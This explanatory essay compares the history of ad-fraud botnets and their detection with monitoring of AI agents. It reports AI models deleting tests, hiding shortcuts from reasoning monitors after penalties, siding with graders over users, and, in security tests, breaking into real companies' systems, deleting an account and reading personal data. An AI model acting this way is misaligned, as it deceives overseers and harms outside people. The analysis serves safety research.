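In November 2026, HUMAN announced that it had disrupted BADBOX 3.0, which ran mostly on cheap TV boxes. *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the scheme made about 40 billion bid requests a day at its peak, more than three times as many as the previous record holder, VASTFLUX. The boxes played video ads in a window their owners never saw, while falsely reporting that they were running well-known streaming apps.

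Each request looked to advertisers as if it came from a popular app in an ordinary home, but some patterns exposed the scheme. A few models of cheap device sent nearly all the requests for one family of apps, while ordinary TV devices spread theirs across many. About 80% of US requests for one app the boxes imitated came through residential proxies, which rent out home internet connections. The seller files described earlier showed no link between the fake apps and the real ones.

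HUMAN calls BADBOX 3.0 the largest ad fraud scheme ever disclosed, measured by bid requests rather than money. It has published no figure for the scheme's earnings. At $20 per thousand views, advertisers would have paid $800,000 a day if one request in 1,000 led to an ad, or $80,000 if one in 10,000 did.

The growth of TV advertising also contributed to the record. BADBOX 3.0 made up a little over 4% of the TV traffic that HUMAN observed. According to HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence and Research Team*, an older scheme, ICEBUCKET, had reached 28% with only 1.9 billion requests a day. If the company counted traffic the same way both times, it saw about 7 billion requests a day then and nearly a trillion in 2026.

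A few weeks earlier, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a separate botnet that included more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google concluded that the boxes' manufacturer, Videostrong, had built a backdoor into them and sold access to criminals. The boxes loaded the malicious software only after a customer first switched them on (Rijo, 2026, *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes*), and Google's certification tests had missed it.

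The table compares the main schemes. An asterisk marks an estimate of earnings from a company that sells detection.

| Scheme | Signal that failed | Known activity | Who exposed it | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbot.A | Many clicks from one address | 2006 | SANS, Panda and RSA | At most $50,000 in attempted fraud against Google (Google) |
| DNSChanger | Automated clicking | 2007–2011 | Trend Micro, FBI and Estonian police | At least $14 million taken in (prosecutors) |
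| ZeroAccess | Lack of sales | Click fraud from 2011 to 2015, with breaks | Security companies, Microsoft and academics | About $100,000 a day lost by advertisers (Pearce and colleagues) |
| Methbot | Data-centre address and website name | 2014–2016 | White Ops | More than $7 million paid by businesses (indictment); $3–5 million a day* (White Ops) |
| 3ve | Home address and website name | 2015–2018 | Google, White Ops, partners and FBI | More than $29 million paid by businesses (indictment) |
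| BADBOX 2.0 | App identity | Disclosed in 2025 | HUMAN, Google and Trend Micro | No estimate |
| SlopAds | Checks of the app | Disclosed in 2025 | HUMAN | No estimate |
| BADBOX 3.0 | App name and home address | Disclosed in 2026 | HUMAN | No estimate |

### How operators kept control of their botnets

Operators had to disguise their clicks and also protect the connection they used to send orders to the hijacked computers. Clickbot.A used one central server at a time, so investigators could stop the orders by seizing that server or persuading the hosting company to disconnect it. But the operator could prepare a second server and tell the computers to switch. Daswani and Stoppelman therefore suggested that it may sometimes be better to leave a click-fraud botnet running for a while, as long as the ad network can recognise its clicks and credit advertisers for them.

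Later botnets used generated domain names. Each infected computer calculates a new list of website names every day and tries them until one responds. The operator uses the same formula, so he knows the names in advance and needs to register only one. Conficker, a malicious program that spread in late 2008, started with 250 names a day, and a later version generated 50,000. If a name cost $10, the operator could keep control for $10 a day, while investigators would have to spend $500,000 a day to register every name first.

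Investigators responded by working out the formula and asking the organisations that manage domain names to block the whole list. They also looked for computers that tried to reach many names that didn't exist, which most computers rarely do. This can reveal an infected computer even if nobody has worked out the formula.

A mistake in ZeroAccess gave researchers a similar opportunity. Serpent looked up 12 domain names that it didn't need, and half of them were unregistered. Pearce and colleagues registered those six and received about 16 million queries in four days, which gave them a nearly complete list of the networks where Serpent was running.

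In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected computers send instructions and software to each other, so there is no central server to seize. ZeroAccess distributed its software this way but relied on central servers for its clicking instructions, so Microsoft could interrupt the fraud but not prevent the operators from restarting it. Investigators can join such a network and request each computer's list of peers, but they may miss many of the infected computers.

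Defenders can disrupt a peer-to-peer botnet by introducing false members and gradually cutting the real ones off from each other. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) describes how the security company CrowdStrike and authorities in four countries did this to more than 15,000 infected computers. Sality had been active since at least 2003, and *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) attributes its long survival to its peer-to-peer design.

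BADBOX 3.0 used another kind of backup. Its devices downloaded their fraud software from public code-sharing websites, and the operators kept copies elsewhere, so blocking one source was not enough to stop the downloads.

None of these changes necessarily made the fake clicks harder to recognise. An ad network usually can't see how a hijacked computer gets its orders, so it has to judge the clicks the same way whether the orders come from one server or from thousands of other computers.

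### What fraudsters changed first

The easiest signals to fake were those the fraudsters filled in themselves. Clickbot.A removed the information showing which page a click had come from, Methbot gave false website names, and BADBOX 3.0 gave false app names. Disguising the connection took more effort because someone had to lease IP addresses or take over home devices. Producing real sales was harder still, and ZeroAccess needed real people to do it.

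Payment may be the most durable signal, since the money has to reach the fraudster. HUMAN Security (2026) describes Low5, a group of more than 3,000 websites and 63 apps that collected advertising money for several schemes, including BADBOX 2.0. Blocking such sites can hurt many schemes at once, even if their fake visitors differ greatly. But Pearce and colleagues found that long chains of resellers hid who was paid for a click, so no single company could follow all the money.

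Real devices became more important over time, but not steadily. Clickbot.A already used home computers in 2006, and Methbot went back to data-centre servers eight years later. A clearer change is that criminals can now rent a home connection without infecting a device themselves. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) lists stolen accounts, ad fraud and the mass collection of web content for AI projects among the uses of these residential proxies. Some AI agents, such as Skyvern, also use them, so an honest agent and an attacker could reach an online shop through the same household's IP address.

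Fraud also moved to places where advertisers paid well but could check little. In 2006 these were small search engines that resold other companies' ads. Streaming TV later became an attractive target because its ads cost more. A scheme called PARETO used nearly a million infected phones to imitate TV devices.

TV ads are harder to check partly because a server often inserts them into the video before it reaches the viewer. The advertiser may then receive data only from the server, not from the TV. ThreatRoundup (2026) notes that BADBOX 3.0 also imitated these servers, sending requests for ads that no device played. PPC Land (2026) reports that another TV scheme, NewsJunkie, exploited a structural weakness of streaming ads and produced up to nearly 2 billion invalid requests a day for a single seller.

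Outsiders, or companies that combined their evidence, exposed most of these schemes. The company that saw the infected device often didn't see the ad sale, and the company that handled the sale saw only what looked like an ordinary home. But the public record probably exaggerates the role of outsiders, because a detection company gains customers by announcing a discovery, while an ad network that blocks a scheme has less reason to announce that it was nearly fooled.

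### Why simple fraud survived

The famous cases are a biased sample of ad fraud schemes. Nobody writes a report about a scheme that a filter stops right away, and the most successful schemes may be missing because nobody has found them. The cases therefore show how detection can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

Some fraud failed early, as Clickbot.A did. Frantzen found it when it was still tiny, and Google recognised its pattern before the software was finished. The early detection was partly luck, because the operator had left the control page open. But Google also got ahead of a new method, since it could link Clickbot.A's clicks despite the program's built-in precautions once investigators had studied it.

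Fraud didn't always become more sophisticated. When ZeroAccess returned in 2014, it had lost its most advanced feature, redirecting people's searches, and went back to clicking in hidden windows. Its operators may have thought that redirecting searches attracted too much attention, or they may have found automatic clicks good enough.

Granville (2007), in *Click Fraud 2007*, observed that foreign proxies and sudden bursts of traffic had once been enough to identify most bad clicks, and that fraudsters were abandoning both. He was right about some signals, but fraudsters were still using false names successfully nearly twenty years later. BADBOX 3.0 imitated real apps. When an app had a seller file, the file did not list BADBOX 3.0, so an advertiser could have rejected the request by checking the file, as had been possible for years.

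When fraud succeeds because nobody used an available signal, better detection research won't fix the problem. An exchange that earns a fee on each sale may have little reason to look closely, and an advertiser may not know that the check exists. AI providers could have the same problem. If a shop's agent has a $50 refund limit but the payment system doesn't enforce it, a dishonest customer could get $200 just by asking for it.

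Persistent simple fraud also makes it harder to judge how good a detector is. A fraudster has little reason to spend money on a better disguise until the old one stops working. If a simple filter catches 90% of fraud this year, that may be because most fraudsters haven't yet needed to avoid it.

### Which patterns need a fraudster

Much of this history happened because fraudsters wanted money and noticed when it stopped. Dishonest users of AI agents fit that description well. If a provider flags accounts that test more than 100 stolen passwords a day, such a user can test 90 on each of several accounts. If one provider monitors closely, the user can move to another or download a model and run it privately. A banned user may just open a new account, much as ZeroAccess's operators replaced their servers.

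Fraudsters can also use their profits to fund more fraud. HUMAN Security's *HUMAN’s Satori Researchers Identify and Disrupt Multi-Layered Ad Fraud and Malvertising Scheme* (2026) describes Trapdoor, a self-sustaining scheme in which malicious ads persuaded people to install apps that then committed ad fraud. Similarly, a dishonest user who makes money with an agent can use it to buy more accounts.

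A model that misbehaves on its own doesn't automatically adapt to detection the way fraudsters do. Suppose an agent deletes tests to make a program appear to work, and the provider starts flagging deleted tests. The agent loses no income, so it has no financial reason to look for a subtler method. It also can't move to a provider with weaker monitoring, although its misconduct may last longer where nobody is looking. The provider might see more problems in poorly monitored tasks and wrongly conclude that the model sought out those tasks, when the problems had only gone uncorrected there.

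A model's misconduct may still change or become harder to detect. A new version may cheat in a different way, and a model that understands it is being monitored might act differently for reasons other than money. But a provider needs evidence of that from the model itself, because the history of ad fraud is a history of human decisions.

Misbehaviour that disappears during tests is less closely linked to profit. SlopAds and XCPE were designed to behave well under inspection, but a model that recognises a test may do the same even if nobody designed it to and it gains nothing by doing so.

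The case for pooling evidence holds even without an adversary, because the provider, the deployer and the website each hold part of the evidence about an agent. This is true whether the agent was working for a criminal, following hidden instructions or had misunderstood an honest request.

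## How detectors inform those they are meant to catch

When an ad network refuses to pay for a click, whoever arranged the click learns something about the network's rules. A monitor for AI agents likewise reveals something about its rules each time it blocks an action. It can also change agents' behaviour through their training, an effect with no close parallel in advertising.

### Why Google kept its rules secret

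If Google announces that it doesn't charge for a second click within one second of the first, an accounting firm that advertises with Google can check its bill, but a dishonest publisher can also read the rule and wait a little longer between clicks. If Google keeps the limit secret, the publisher has to guess it, and the firm can't find out why it paid $6 for one click and nothing for another.

Tuzhilin described a dilemma he called the "Fundamental Problem" of paying per click. Publishing the filters for invalid clicks would invite massive fraud, but keeping them secret left advertisers unable to verify a charge or properly dispute it, because the filters were the only working definition of an invalid click.

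He saw two partial solutions. Advertisers could trust Google, but that was a lot to ask, since Google earned money from every invalid click it failed to catch. Alternatively, an independent auditor could examine the advertiser's own click records. The auditor would have no working definition of an invalid click either, so if the auditor and Google disagreed about a click, neither could prove the other wrong.

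Some rules are safe to publish. If a shop announces that its agent can refund at most $50 per customer, and the payment system enforces this, a customer who knows the limit still can't get more. That limit is exactly what the shop wants, whereas the one-second rule is only a stand-in for what Google wants to know, and a worthless click can pass it. A provider of AI agents can therefore publish what agents may do without disclosing the signs it uses to spot misbehaviour.

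### What a refusal gives away

Fraudsters can still infer a secret rule from the network's reactions. Suppose a network accepts clicks from one computer up to a limit between 1 and 1,000 and rejects the rest. Anyone who can see whether the network accepted a given number of clicks can halve the range with each test, starting at 500. Ten tests are enough to find the limit, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. In general, finding one of *N* possible limits takes about log<sub>2</sub> *N* tests. A range of 1 to 1,000,000 would take only 20, so the network gains little by choosing from a wider range.

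The network gains much more by answering slowly. A fraudster who needs ten answers to find the network's limit takes ten days if the answers come daily and ten months if they come monthly. If the network also changes the limit every six months, the fraudster gets only six monthly answers before each change, which leaves about 16 possible limits.

This calculation assumes one test at a time. Someone with many accounts can get many answers in the same month, so delay works better if the network can also link accounts. On the other hand, real filters combine several conditions, and a rejected click doesn't show which one it failed.

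### Daily totals and late corrections

In 2006, Google told advertisers how many clicks on an ad it had counted as invalid, normally over periods of at least a day, but refused to say which ones. If an ad received 40 clicks in a day and Google counted five as invalid, there were 658,008 possible sets of five. A total reveals much more when there are few clicks. If the ad received only one click that day, the total showed whether Google had rejected it.

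The Media Rating Council uses similar reasoning in its standard for measurement companies. Companies must report how much general invalid traffic they removed, which reveals little because many of the checks rely on shared lists. For sophisticated invalid traffic, the Council lets companies deduct it later and report only a total for the campaign, so that fraudsters can't work out the detection method from individual decisions.

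The Council also warns that refusing a suspicious ad request immediately is "particularly prone to telegraphing detection techniques". The seller sees that no ad arrived and can change the traffic and try again. Removing a view from the count afterwards is harder to notice. A company can also decide in advance that a view is invalid, let the ad appear anyway, and leave the view out of the final count. Companies may block traffic immediately, but they must also check it afterwards.

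### What secrecy costs honest people

Suppose the accounting firm spends $100 a day on a month-long campaign, and 40% of the visits it pays for come from a botnet. Corrections for sophisticated invalid traffic may arrive up to 14 days after the campaign ends. By then the firm has spent $3,000, including $1,200 on bot visits. Even if it gets that money back, it has lost a month in which it could have advertised somewhere better.

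If a measurement company wrongly removes an honest blogger's traffic, the Council's standard lets him ask why and challenge the decision. But the company must leave out any details that could endanger its methods, so he has to defend himself without seeing the evidence. These rights apply mainly to significant amounts, which the Council usually takes to mean at least 5% of reported activity. A blogger who wrongly loses $40 of his $1,000 monthly income, or 4%, may get no explanation.

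The Council limits this secrecy. A company that withholds information must have auditable evidence of the risk, and the Council encourages it to let customers inspect the results in person.

Delaying the response is a reasonable compromise for fake ad views, because a late correction can return most of the money. Providers of AI agents have less room for delay. They have to stop dangerous actions, such as deleting a customer database, at once, even though this reveals to the user that the monitor detected them. They can wait before closing an account if no one can use it to do serious harm in the meantime.

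Providers also owe honest users some explanation. A security professional whose agent keeps stopping needs to know whether to rephrase the request, ask for special access or appeal. The provider can say that the request looked like an attack on someone else's system without revealing the monitor's score or threshold.

### Three ways agents' behaviour can adapt

The closest parallel to a publisher who commits ad fraud is a human user who learns from refusals and bans. Slow answers, vague totals and changing limits hinder both for the same reasons.

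Training can also adapt an agent to a monitor, even if nobody is trying to evade the monitor. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers may subtract points when a monitor flags an attempt.

In a hypothetical example, an agent gets 10 points if its program passes the tests. Honest attempts earn 4 points on average because many fail. Cheating always passes, but the agent loses 20 points if the monitor detects it. The monitor catches a crude way of cheating 80% of the time, so crude cheating earns 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −6 points on average. It catches a subtler way only 10% of the time, so subtle cheating earns 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8 points. Training will therefore make crude cheating rarer, and it will make subtle cheating more common than honest work if the agent sometimes happens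 to try it.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, makes the general argument. If breaking a safety rule earns more than obeying it, even after penalties, training can favour breaking it, and further training can make the agent better at avoiding the monitor. Cheating pays whenever

*G* > *pL*,

where *G* is the extra reward from cheating, *p* the chance that the monitor notices, and *L* the penalty. In the example, *G* is 6 and *pL* is 2 for the subtle method, so a penalty above 60 points would make it unprofitable. A larger penalty also makes false alarms more costly, and no penalty works if the monitor never notices. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) adds that trainers can raise a penalty when they see that cheating still pays, but can't set one for temptations that never arise in training.

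The defences used in advertising don't help here. The training software scores every attempt, perhaps millions of them, and if the monitor's verdict is part of the score, nobody can hide the verdict from the training process.

A model may also reason about being watched and act on what it believes the monitor checks for. Fraudsters reason similarly, but a model can do this without having learned about the monitor by testing it.

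Training can produce a model that follows a rule only when somebody might notice. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue in *Norms at a Price* that scores can't distinguish this model from one that always follows the rule, because every scored attempt is observed. Training doesn't necessarily produce the first kind, however. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* points out that a preference for simple solutions would favour the model that always obeys, while models' existing ability to recognise tests favours the one that obeys only when it might be noticed. These arguments are theoretical, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

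### A penalty on written reasoning

Google accidentally produced an example of the training effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

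*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% drop was in how often words associated with cheating appeared in the model's reasoning. Over the same period, features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored only the words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

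If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Shortcuts that went unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because suspicious features aren't the same as confirmed shortcuts, but it shows that a 61% fall in telltale words is compatible with a much smaller fall in openly admitted cheating.

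In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model write about cheating less, but weaker evidence that it caused more cheating, since the quoted comparison covers only the mentions. It also doesn't show that the model was deliberately hiding anything, because training can remove words from a model's reasoning even if the model has no plan to deceive. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Google gives it as an example of why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning.

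Other developers have reason to be careful too. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argued that readable reasoning is a useful but possibly fragile way to detect misbehaviour, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

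### Models that side with their grader

It is hard to tell whether a model is acting to please its grader or to do what the user wants, because both usually lead to the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

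The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leaders preferred, not how models behaved, so a copy couldn't imitate behavior it had read about. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job.

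| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Most of the difference therefore came from the other copy, which became honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. This suggests the model had already been acting as if finishing the task was what counted.

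The same trend appeared in choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. When the researchers set two of those three against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and on short programming tasks it correctly identified that party for each model. But the experiments measured what models do after researchers have planted a belief, mostly in programming, so they don't show how often released models think about a grader in ordinary work. The researchers' definition of a grader includes a monitor that watches a deployed model, but they didn't test one.

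A monitor can't rely on the model to write about its grader. In tests designed to reveal this tendency, the o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts but discussed the grader in only 30% to 32%. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

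Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a test of this ability, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet.

The o3 copies changed their behaviour after reading documents, without a single refusal or ban, so slow and vague reporting wouldn't have prevented the change. Future models could therefore learn from a detailed public description of a monitor if it ends up in their training data. The effect would probably be much weaker than in the experiment, where each copy read about 20 million tokens of documents on the same subject. Developers shouldn't stop publishing altogether, because outsiders need some description to judge a monitor, but they might keep exact thresholds and test cases out of training data.

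### Whether to train on what a detector finds

These results support keeping some detectors out of training and using them only to check its outcome. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 tasks. One monitor reads the agent's reasoning and catches 80 of the 100 cases. Another compares the program's files before and after the work and catches 60. The developer trains the agent with a penalty for whatever the first monitor flags, and afterwards that monitor flags only 8.

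The agent may be cheating much less, or it may be cheating in ways the first monitor can't detect. If the second monitor's count has fallen from 60 to 6, the agent has probably improved. If it has only fallen to 55, the agent still cheats but has mostly stopped writing about it. If the developer had used both monitors to penalize the agent, neither count would be a reliable check.

The separation is never complete. If a developer trains eight versions of an agent and releases the one that the second monitor flags least, that monitor has also influenced the result. But choosing one version out of eight provides at most as much information as three yes-or-no answers, while a penalty applied in a million sessions can provide as much as a million such answers. Information leaks slowly, as it does from an ad network that gives feedback once a month, but the leak grows if developers keep making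 such choices for years.

The obvious objection is that the faults the second monitor finds will remain if nobody trains against them. If it finds that an agent deletes other people's files, leaving that fault in place to protect the monitor would be strange. The developer's job is to make the agent safe, and a monitor is of limited use if nobody may fix the problems it finds.

Sometimes the developer can remove the cause of cheating without using the monitor's verdict as a penalty. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested seven models on programming tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of them cheated to satisfy the test in 88% of comparable runs. When the researchers added one sentence telling the models whether to prioritize the test or the specification, none cheated in 280 runs, and in 279 they left the test failing and reported the conflict.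 A developer could also prevent agents from changing the test files.

This works only when the developer can identify the cause. In Kouremetis's cybersecurity exercises, agents still cheated in 8.5% of runs despite strict warnings. Some faults will need further training, and even that may not remove them. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that seeks reward may learn only that a particular act is no longer rewarded, without changing its goal. They cite earlier research in which safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

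Not everyone agrees that developers should avoid grading a model's written reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in an issue brief that future research may favour grading it, even if this makes the reasoning harder to monitor. That could be worthwhile if it greatly reduced actual misbehaviour. Google's accidental run doesn't support this, since signs of cheating increased, but one small run with a penalty applied by mistake is hardly a fair test of a carefully designed method.

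For serious faults, it is usually better to fix the cause if possible, use one detector to train against what remains, and check the result with another that uses different evidence. If the second detector finds the fault as often as before, the developer knows the training has failed and can try something else before releasing the agent.

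## Refunds, deterrence and harm that cannot be undone

Advertisers could tolerate imperfect detection largely because ad networks can refund them later, but a refund can't undo some of the mistakes an AI agent makes.

### Crediting a missed click

Suppose Google charges the accounting firm $60 for ten fake clicks, and an investigator discovers them three weeks later. Google can credit the firm $60 and improve the filter that missed the clicks. If it closes the account of the publisher responsible, it credits advertisers for every click on his site over a certain period, including the valid ones.

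Tuzhilin thought it acceptable that Google often fixed its filters only after an attack had got past them, because the credits left advertisers with little more than some worry and the trouble of asking for a refund. He warned that where the damage is irreversible, as it can be with computer viruses or terrorism, "only proactive detection methods are acceptable".

Google now shows advertisers more about these credits than it did in 2006. Google's *Late Invalid Traffic credits invoice display settings* explains that month-end invoices list late credits unless the customer opts out. *About the Invalid Activity Credit Report* describes a report that links credits to individual campaigns, and PPC Land (2026) notes that the report also adjusts each campaign's results. If the accounting firm paid $540 for clicks that brought it three customers, a late credit of $30 lowers its cost per customer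 from $180 to $170.

In November 2026, Google began showing advertisers how much money fraud detection and automatic credits had saved them (Adegbola, 2026, *Google Ads launches Invalid Traffic Overview Card*). The total doesn't show how well detection works, since it could rise just because there was more fraud to catch.

### Making fraud lose money

A credit repays the advertiser, but a publisher who has already been paid may keep the money. Google wanted fraud to cost more than it earned, so that a rational fraudster would move to another network. Paying publishers later brings a network closer to that goal, even without a better detector.

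Suppose a dishonest blogger spends $200 on a scheme that earns $50 a day, and the network has a 5% chance of catching him each day. The scheme lasts 20 days on average, so he can expect to earn about $1,000, or $800 after his costs. If the network pays him daily, he keeps all of it even after the network catches him.

Now suppose the network holds each payment for 30 days and, when it catches him, cancels the payments it still holds. He receives a given day's $50 only if he avoids being caught for the next 30 days, which has a 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21.5%, chance of happening. His expected income falls to about $215, which leaves a profit of about $15. With a 32-day hold, he would expect to lose money.

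In general, if a scheme earns *r* a day, the daily chance of detection is *p*, and the network holds payments for *D* days,

expected income = (*r*/*p*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*D*</sup>.

A delay works best against schemes that the network would soon catch anyway. If the daily chance of detection is only 1%, the blogger can expect $5,000 without a delay and about $3,700 with a 30-day delay. The network would have to hold his money for more than ten months to make the scheme unprofitable. The formula assumes that the network can catch him as easily after he stops as before, which may be too optimistic.

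In *Delaying Payment to Deter Online Advertising Fraud*, Edelman proposed delaying payments to affiliates, websites that earn a commission when a visitor they send to a shop buys something. Shops usually expelled a cheating affiliate and withheld only the current month's commission, so a cheat had little to lose by trying. In Edelman's example, a shop with a 50% chance of catching a cheat in one month might have an 80% chance in three. He suggested paying honest affiliates a bonus for waiting and paying trusted ones sooner.

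Edelman estimated that delaying payment by two to four months could remove more than 70% of fraud without reducing profits, according to Chief Marketer's *How To Reduce Affiliate Fraud*. He calculated this from data on a network with 4,357 affiliates, but nobody had tried the delay on them. In 2008, Amazon paid affiliates about 60 days after the end of each month, and Google paid publishers after about 30. Some other networks offered weekly payment to their highest earners. That probably helped them keep good affiliates, but it also meant that the most successful cheats got paid soonest.

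### Publishers who earn too much per visitor

Dave, Guha and Zhang (*ViceROI*, 2013) used the economics of fraud to detect it. They reasoned that because a fraudster risks losing his account or going to prison, he will commit fraud only if it pays better than honest publishing. An ad network can see how much a publisher earns from each visitor, though not his costs.

ViceROI adds up what each visitor's clicks earned a publisher over a few weeks. Because these sums vary enormously, it puts them on a logarithmic scale and ranks them from lowest to highest. It then compares the publisher with the average of about ten honest ones at 100 points along the ranking. If the differences total more than a set threshold, the network stops charging for clicks by visitors in the abnormal part of the ranking. For example, a typical visitor might earn an honest blogger 50 cents and a dishonest one $5. The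 network doesn't need to know whether the dishonest blogger used a botnet or a misleading page.

The researchers tested ViceROI on three weeks of clicks from a large ad network. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, its recall was 23.6% and its precision was 88.3%. The recall is low, but ViceROI was meant to work alongside the network's nearly one hundred existing filters, and the researchers ranked only one of those above it. These figures imply a base rate of about 14%, so precision would be far lower for rare misbehaviour.

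ViceROI caught at least six kinds of fraud without special settings for any of them. The researchers checked about a hundred of the flagged websites by hand and found no obvious mistakes, though they couldn't explain how several of the sites operated. UC San Diego announced that a major ad network had adopted the approach with "an immediate major impact", but the university was promoting its own researcher's work.

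Unlike a secret click limit, this method still works reasonably well when fraudsters know about it, because they can avoid it only by earning less per visitor. In simulations, a botnet escaped detection only after growing about a hundredfold with no increase in revenue. A fraudster who mixed in honest visitors escaped detection once they made up about half of his traffic. He could also split his income among several publisher accounts, but each would need its own bank account.

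AI providers would find the method hard to copy because they rarely know what a user earns with an agent. A payment company or an online marketplace might know, but the method would still miss a model that misbehaves without its user's direction.

### Paying only for results

Ad networks can also make fraud more expensive by linking payment to what visitors do after they click, but this gives fraudsters a reason to fake purchases and sign-ups too.

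Dave and colleagues looked for such fakes by placing a nonsense ad that led to a nonsense form, with fields for a "mobile pen number" and an "eyelid email". In 26 days, 734 visitors submitted it. Of these, 422 came through two sites linked to the ZeroAccess malware, which waited 60 to 160 seconds and then submitted the form empty. They also found a gambling site that gave people free chips for clicking on ads and filling in forms. They recommended that networks count only substantial purchases, which cost money to fake.

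Fraud can occur even when a purchase is real, because someone can claim credit for a sale they didn't cause. Edelman describes "cookie-stuffing", in which an affiliate gets credit for visitors who never clicked on its link. Suppose a shoe shop pays a 10% commission, and an affiliate secretly puts its tracking cookie in a visitor's browser. If the visitor later buys a $100 pair of shoes, the shop pays the affiliate $10 for a customer it would have had anyway. A filter that looks for bots won't catch this, because the customer and the sale are both real.

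An affiliate could also buy the shoes itself, collect the commission and return them. The shop can prevent this by delaying the commission until the deadline for returns has passed.

### What arrests and takedowns achieved

Arrests matter most for fraud that runs for years, as DNSChanger did, because prison is then a much greater threat than losing the payments that ad networks still hold. If that group's $14 million came in steadily over four years and ad networks had held every payment for 30 days, it would have lost only about $290,000, or 2% of the total, when the police arrived.

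Takedowns could stop a scheme within hours, as with 3ve. But when the operators remained free, the scheme often came back, as ZeroAccess and BADBOX did.

It is harder to tell whether prosecutions discouraged anyone else. People who decide against fraud don't appear in any record, and estimates of total fraud are too rough to show a moderate fall. *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* gives some reason for doubt. In its economic model, strict laws against dishonest publishers sometimes fail to reduce fraud, possibly because the ad network chooses how strict its detector is and may relax it once the law has driven some of the cheats away.

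### Who has something to lose

A dishonest user of AI agents may respond to penalties much as a fraudulent publisher does, but an AI provider has less to threaten him with. An ad network can withhold the money it owes a publisher, whereas an AI user pays the provider, so a ban may cost him only the rest of a $20 subscription. A provider could demand a deposit, check users' identities or restrict what new accounts can do, but these would all burden honest users too.

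Penalties can also deter a careless deployer. If a shop lets its agent give unlimited refunds and loses $200, it has a good reason to set a limit. It has less reason to guard against harm to others, such as the agent sending customers' addresses to a stranger, unless the law makes the shop pay for that harm.

A model has no money or freedom to lose. Its provider can retrain or withdraw it, and a court may be able to hold its makers liable. Penalties in training work by changing the model, whereas a fine deters a publisher who weighs it against his profits.

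### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information by hacking a fictional target. The instructions did not say which systems the model was allowed to attack. They said it had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside company's test environment had left it connected.

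Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen real systems ran it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies checking new software. But one system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's. It downloaded user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted an account.

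An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down after 24 hours, then broke into an unrelated company's system nearby. It stopped when it identified the company as real, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the session from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of attempts.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally cut off its own target. It tried eight times to abandon the test, but the command for doing so didn't work. It eventually took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

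Nobody noticed these incidents at the time. Anthropic began searching old transcripts on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into another company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs and found three of the incidents within a day, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified the affected companies on July 27, and the two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. The search missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January and was not discovered until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

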